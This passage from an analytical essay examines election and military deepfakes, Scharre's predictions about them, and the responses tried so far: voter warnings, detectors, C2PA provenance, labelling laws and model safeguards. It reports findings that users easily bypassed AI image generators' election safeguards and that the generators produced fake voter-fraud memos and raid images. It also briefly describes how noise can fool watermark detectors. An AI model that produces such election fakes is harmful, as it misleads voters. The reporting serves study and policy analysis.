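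Tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, fit this explanation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently pushed back against common election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated media, even when they had made it themselves. A day-old video lacks the years of published rebuttals that well-known falsehoods have had. Scharre told AFP in 2019 that "it may be too late" once a video has gone viral.

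Nobody knows how many such cases there have been. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) describes the most widely reported count, which comes from Surfshark, a privacy software company. Surfshark found 235 election-related incidents in 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. The earliest were in India and the United States in 2020. Surfshark counted incidents reported in the news media, so the figure partly reflects where journalists were looking. Official records can be even less informative. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, notes that in three years nobody has reported an election deepfake through the procedure in Taiwan's election law, although Taiwan is a principal target of Chinese information manipulation.

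Scharre was right that people would use deepfakes in elections, but there is much less evidence that deepfakes change votes. The Talarico video got 850,000 views, but experiments suggest that seeing a deepfake affects people less than one might fear. Helmus describes a study of more than 7,000 people who were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw a fake video of it than when they read about it. The videos had only small effects on their attitudes and intentions. In another experiment, deepfakes left viewers uncertain more often than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This loss of trust is closer to the harm that worries Fallis than to a successful smear.

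### Can voters and armies do what courts do?

Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher writing in the *George Washington Law Review*, think society can cope with deepfakes. They assume, pessimistically, that some fakes will eventually be free to make and impossible to tell from real recordings by any technical means. Even then, they argue, courts would face nothing fundamentally new, because witnesses have always been able to lie and people could fake paintings and photographs a century ago. Courts responded by refusing to take evidence at face value. Each side challenges what the other presents, and jurors weigh a recording along with its context, such as who made it and what else supports it.

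They expect jurors, and eventually everyone else, to become better judges of media for the same reason. They write that any approach that works against perfect fakes in court could also work outside it.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody will be able to know anything. In the senator example, a trial would bring in bank records, witnesses and the person who filmed the video, which could move the probability well above or far below 53 percent. Elections have some of the same checks, since candidates have a strong incentive to challenge a fake and reporters can investigate it.

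But a trial works partly because nobody has to decide until both sides have finished. Texans could vote on the day the Talarico video appeared, before anyone had published a reliable account of it. Jurors also have to hear the rebuttal, while many voters who saw the accusation will never see the correction. A judge can make a defendant who calls a video fake answer questions about it, whereas a politician can make the same claim at a rally without answering any. The comparison with courts therefore seems to hold for what historians will conclude about an election, but much less for what voters believe on election day.

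War is an even harder case because much of the best evidence is secret. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, warns that AI-enabled deception could cancel out the strategic effect of a successful strike. Intelligence agencies might have to declassify sensitive information to be believed, and even that might not be enough. A 2023 University College Cork study, cited in GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*, found that some people were already dismissing real videos of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes.

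In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, gave a similar warning at a symposium in Honolulu. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports his view that even basic AI tools are making commanders and civilian officials less sure that they can trust what reaches them digitally. His own staff, he said, had played tricks on him with AI, and anyone outside the group probably could not have told the difference.

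Bradley said that doubt about what is true would weaken the ability of the United States to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter an attack or defend against one. The "large conflict" in the headline goes further than any of his quoted remarks, but there is a plausible route from such doubt to war. If an aggressor expects its opponents to spend the first days arguing over whether footage of an attack is real, it may judge that it can get away with attacking.

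A forged video of an attack could also provoke a real one, a scenario suggested by films about accidental war. This seems less likely between major powers, whose armed forces have satellites and radar and would not have to rely on a clip from social media. It is easier to imagine if a government has few sensors of its own, or if a fake atrocity enrages the public before officials can disprove it.

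Bradley's remedy is to expose hostile behaviour early and credibly, which requires monitoring. A former State Department official told Defense One that the United States had given up much of its capacity to do this under the new Trump administration, and said, "we are largely flying blind". According to the official, the bodies that no longer exist include the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the centre that Brandt used to direct.

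## The responses Scharre favours and how well they work

In the 2019 interview in which he predicted election deepfakes, Scharre told Lever that there was "an arms race" between the people making the videos and the researchers building tools to detect them. He called public awareness an important response, because it would make people more sceptical of what they used to accept as proof. In *Four Battlegrounds*, he adds a political response, arguing that democracies should work together to lead in AI and shape the rules for its use.

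He also co-wrote the 2018 CNAS report, which suggested that provenance records might help, and the study of malicious uses from the same year, which recommended that AI researchers let the risk of misuse influence their work. Other people proposed the legal duties to label AI-made images and the election safeguards in chatbots, both discussed below.

### Teaching people to doubt

Awareness has an advantage over detection because viewers can be wary before a video appears. This matters if, as Scharre said, it may be too late once the video has gone viral. But wary viewers may also reject genuine videos, and the liar's dividend depends on their doing so.

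Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two online survey experiments, described in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). They warned some participants about deepfakes and showed them political videos. The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think the video they had watched was fake, even when it was real.

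A simple example shows why this is a bad trade. Suppose someone watches 100 clips, of which 10 are fake. If they believe everything, they make 10 mistakes. If a warning leads them to reject 20 clips at random, they will on average make 26 mistakes, by believing 8 fakes and rejecting 18 genuine clips. Such doubt reduces mistakes only when more than half of the clips are fake, although someone who thinks smears do much more harm than false denials might still prefer it.

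People might get better at dealing with fakes with practice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the threat to elections will go away once "everyone gets used to it". The writer Nicholas Carr disagrees, arguing in *What Happens When AI-Generated Lies Are More Compelling than the Truth?* (Behavioral Scientist) that people who take fakes for granted may stop treating anything as evidence. The experiments by Ternovski and his colleagues fit Carr's view better, but they tested warnings given shortly before a video, which is very different from years of living with fakes.

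Narrower advice might do less damage. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center discusses the center's advice that voters check a claim with an election office or an independent fact-checker before sharing it, and be especially wary of scandals that surface close to election day. This advice directs viewers to a video's source and timing, which they have some chance of learning about, rather than to whether it looks real. It would still make voters more suspicious of a true scandal that broke late.

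Many people now check claims by asking a chatbot. Journalists at NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Chatbots also rebutted falsehoods in the Brennan Center's tests, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages the Trump administration had taken down.

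Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got worse results when it asked chatbots about fakes circulating online. Several models gave it misinformation both before and after it published articles on the subject. A data void can explain the earlier errors, as it may in the Talarico case, but not the later ones. Publishing a correction quickly is evidently not enough to get it into a chatbot's answers.

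### The detection contest

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist whom AFP interviewed alongside Scharre, looked for deepfakes partly by measuring how often the person on screen blinked. People in early deepfakes blinked too little because the software had learned their faces from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. A forger who knows this can defeat the test by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data.

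Subtler clues, such as odd jumps in brightness between pixels, have the same weakness, because a forger can train a generator to lower the score a detector gives its images. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, makes a similar argument and adds that some people think any attempt to identify AI-made material from its content is doomed. That seems too strong, since many forgers use ready-made tools and never train against a detector. Lyu himself told AFP that it was "more important to disrupt the process than to analyze the videos".

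Detectors do badly even on ordinary fakes from the internet. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues tested them on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower for video than they had on older test sets, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

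Proving that a picture is real is harder still. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) describe two photographs of US senator Mitch McConnell from July 2026. The first was a fake that showed him on life support, and tools eventually caught it because the generator had embedded an invisible watermark. A few days later, his office released a genuine photograph to end speculation about his health. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others reported a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was authentic. A watermark is good evidence that a picture is fake, but a missing one shows very little because many generators don't add them.

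Watermark detectors can help people dismiss real images as fake. Soheil Feizi, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Maryland, says in TRAILS's *How Can Government Fight Back Against Disinformation?* that he can add a little noise to a real image and make a detector flag it as watermarked. A politician's allies could do this to an embarrassing photograph and then cite the detector's result to claim that the photograph is AI-generated.

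Scharre describes the underlying weakness in *Four Battlegrounds*, although his examples concern other systems. *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Levenson, 2024) mentions AI that failed because of a sticker on a stop sign or a simple facial disguise. Scharre warns that countries that do not address such flaws from the start risk building AI that is "highly vulnerable to attack". A deepfake detector is also an AI system, and Feizi's noise works much like the sticker.

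Detection is probably most useful to specialists. Tech Policy Press suggests it may never give the public a quick way to check an image, but will still help journalists, lawyers and security agencies. But journalists at a workshop that Schellmann and Kshirsagar describe said a 70 percent confidence rating was no help to a reporter, who often cannot explain where the number came from. A reporter could in principle combine the rating with other evidence, as in the example of the senator and the bribe. This only works if the tool is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives that rating, and its accuracy on one set of images may not hold for another.

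### Signed records and labels

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), led by technology companies, has developed an open standard for provenance records. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image. The camera signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signed record, called a manifest, to the file. If someone later crops the photograph, the editing software records the change in the manifest, computes a new hash and signs again. A reader's software can then check the signatures and follow the record back to the camera.

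A valid manifest shows that nobody has changed the file since the last signature, but not whether the scene was staged. If Storm-1516 hired an actor to play a whistleblower and filmed him with a C2PA camera, the video would have a valid manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Deepfakes, Disinformation, and the Battle for Digital Trust* reports a similar reservation from DiResta. She considers these records valuable, but says they do not solve the problem of real material taken out of context, or stop people from sharing whatever suits their identity.

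Keeping the manifest attached is difficult too. An engineer at a North American news organisation told the workshop that its software for importing pictures stripped the manifest until the organisation persuaded the vendor to fix it. The organisation's publishing system still removed the manifest afterwards. Many social media platforms also strip this data, so people who see a photograph there often have no record to check. The 2018 CNAS report expressed doubt that provenance would mature in time, and so far it has been right.

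If manifests did become common, people might distrust any picture that lacked one. Schellmann and Kshirsagar point out that photographers in hostile places deliberately carry cameras without the standard, for fear that someone could use the data to track them. Pictures from some of the most dangerous reporting would then look less trustworthy. One established news organisation declined to join C2PA because it thought its name was already a guarantee and that adding a second might weaken it.

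Labelling laws focus instead on marking the fakes. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to include provenance data in images their tools generate and to offer the public free detection tools. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires AI-made content to be marked in a machine-readable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it.

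The Californian law has a gap, because a company can use a format that other companies' tools cannot read. Norden said that, of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested after the law took effect, only Google's Gemini read the data and became better at identifying AI images. It also became more careful to say when the data was inconclusive. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were still not checking for the labels.

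Better software could fix that fairly easily, but not the problems Feizi raises. People can remove watermarks, and American labelling laws do not bind foreign developers. Labels will catch careless forgers, as in the McConnell case, but miss many determined ones.

### Limits on the models

OpenAI tried to limit who could run GPT-2. Companies that let the public use their models now rely more on limiting what the models will do, but these limits are weak against election fakes. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of tests. In September 2026, Norden and Harris wrote in *The Second AI Election* that users could easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular AI models.

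In the Brennan Center's tests between February and August 2026, every tool produced convincing false content. The results included a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and a fake picture of a raid on a voter registration drive. According to a response from xAI's chatbot Grok, its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Ahmed describes how three companies' tools had changed by October.

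| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Sometimes produced realistic fakes; its faster version was more permissive than its slower one | Produced only cartoons in response to election fraud prompts; the slower version refused to make a fake memo |
| Gemini (Google) | Put a visible watermark on its images | No longer did so |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |

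In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded that, of the companies behind the six image generators they retested, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its progress suggests that the others could do more if they wanted to. But one company can achieve only so much, because a forger needs only one permissive tool. Some tools left out an incriminating detail instead of refusing a request, and in one case a competitor's tool then added it.

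Technology companies face little outside pressure to improve. Before the 2024 elections, they signed an accord in Munich that promised to keep AI from harming elections. Norden said that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reporting on whether the companies had kept their promises.

Open weights weaken these limits further. ADL's *The Safety Divide* found that people could easily manipulate open-source models into writing antisemitic and dangerous content. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least watch for abuse. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some of the stories had already appeared in legitimate outlets by the time OpenAI stopped the operation. If the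 Iranians had run an open model on their own machines, no company could have monitored how they used it.

Scharre's later work on model access is about more powerful systems. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2024 CNAS report, he projected how much computing power the most advanced models would need and how falling costs would spread access to their abilities. Rules based on computing power make more sense for the dangers he ranks highest, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, than for disinformation. Faking a photograph of a ballot box does not require one of the most advanced models, so such rules would probably not affect most forgers.

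### Rules among democracies

Scharre's broadest recommendation is political. He writes that unless democracies lead in AI and shape its rules together, they risk "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism". Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, accepts much of his programme for competing with China. But Siddarth (2023) argues in *Reimagining Democracy’s Defense* that Scharre does not answer his own call in the book for democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance".

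Siddarth asks what democracies should do about the few companies that control the most advanced models, and how they should support people whose work AI disrupts. Her main complaint is that citizens have almost no say in how their institutions adopt AI. Scharre argues that democracies' approaches have legitimacy because people can vote, unlike in China. Siddarth replies that voting gives the public little influence over AI unless people also have ways to weigh its risks and benefits. Among other things, she proposes an international body, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to track AI's effects on society.

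In Scharre's defence, he wrote a book about power between states and never promised a full theory of democratic government. He also acknowledged the gap in 2023, when he told NPR that democracies were still debating what their model should be. Siddarth herself credits him with parts of an agenda, including less biased AI and common technical standards among allies. Levenson liked the book but thought professionals might be frustrated by how many good points it "only touched upon".

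The idea of common standards for deepfakes deserves more attention than it gets in either review. If allied governments agreed on one format for labels, any chatbot or platform could read them, which would close the gap in California's law. Those governments could also require platforms to keep manifests attached, though neither step would bind a hostile state.

Siddarth's complaint about who gets a say also applies here. Technology companies lead the main provenance standard, and Schellmann and Kshirsagar found that developers had built many deepfake detectors without involving journalists, platform engineers or audiences. They link this lack of involvement to the tools being hard to use and newsrooms being slow to adopt them.
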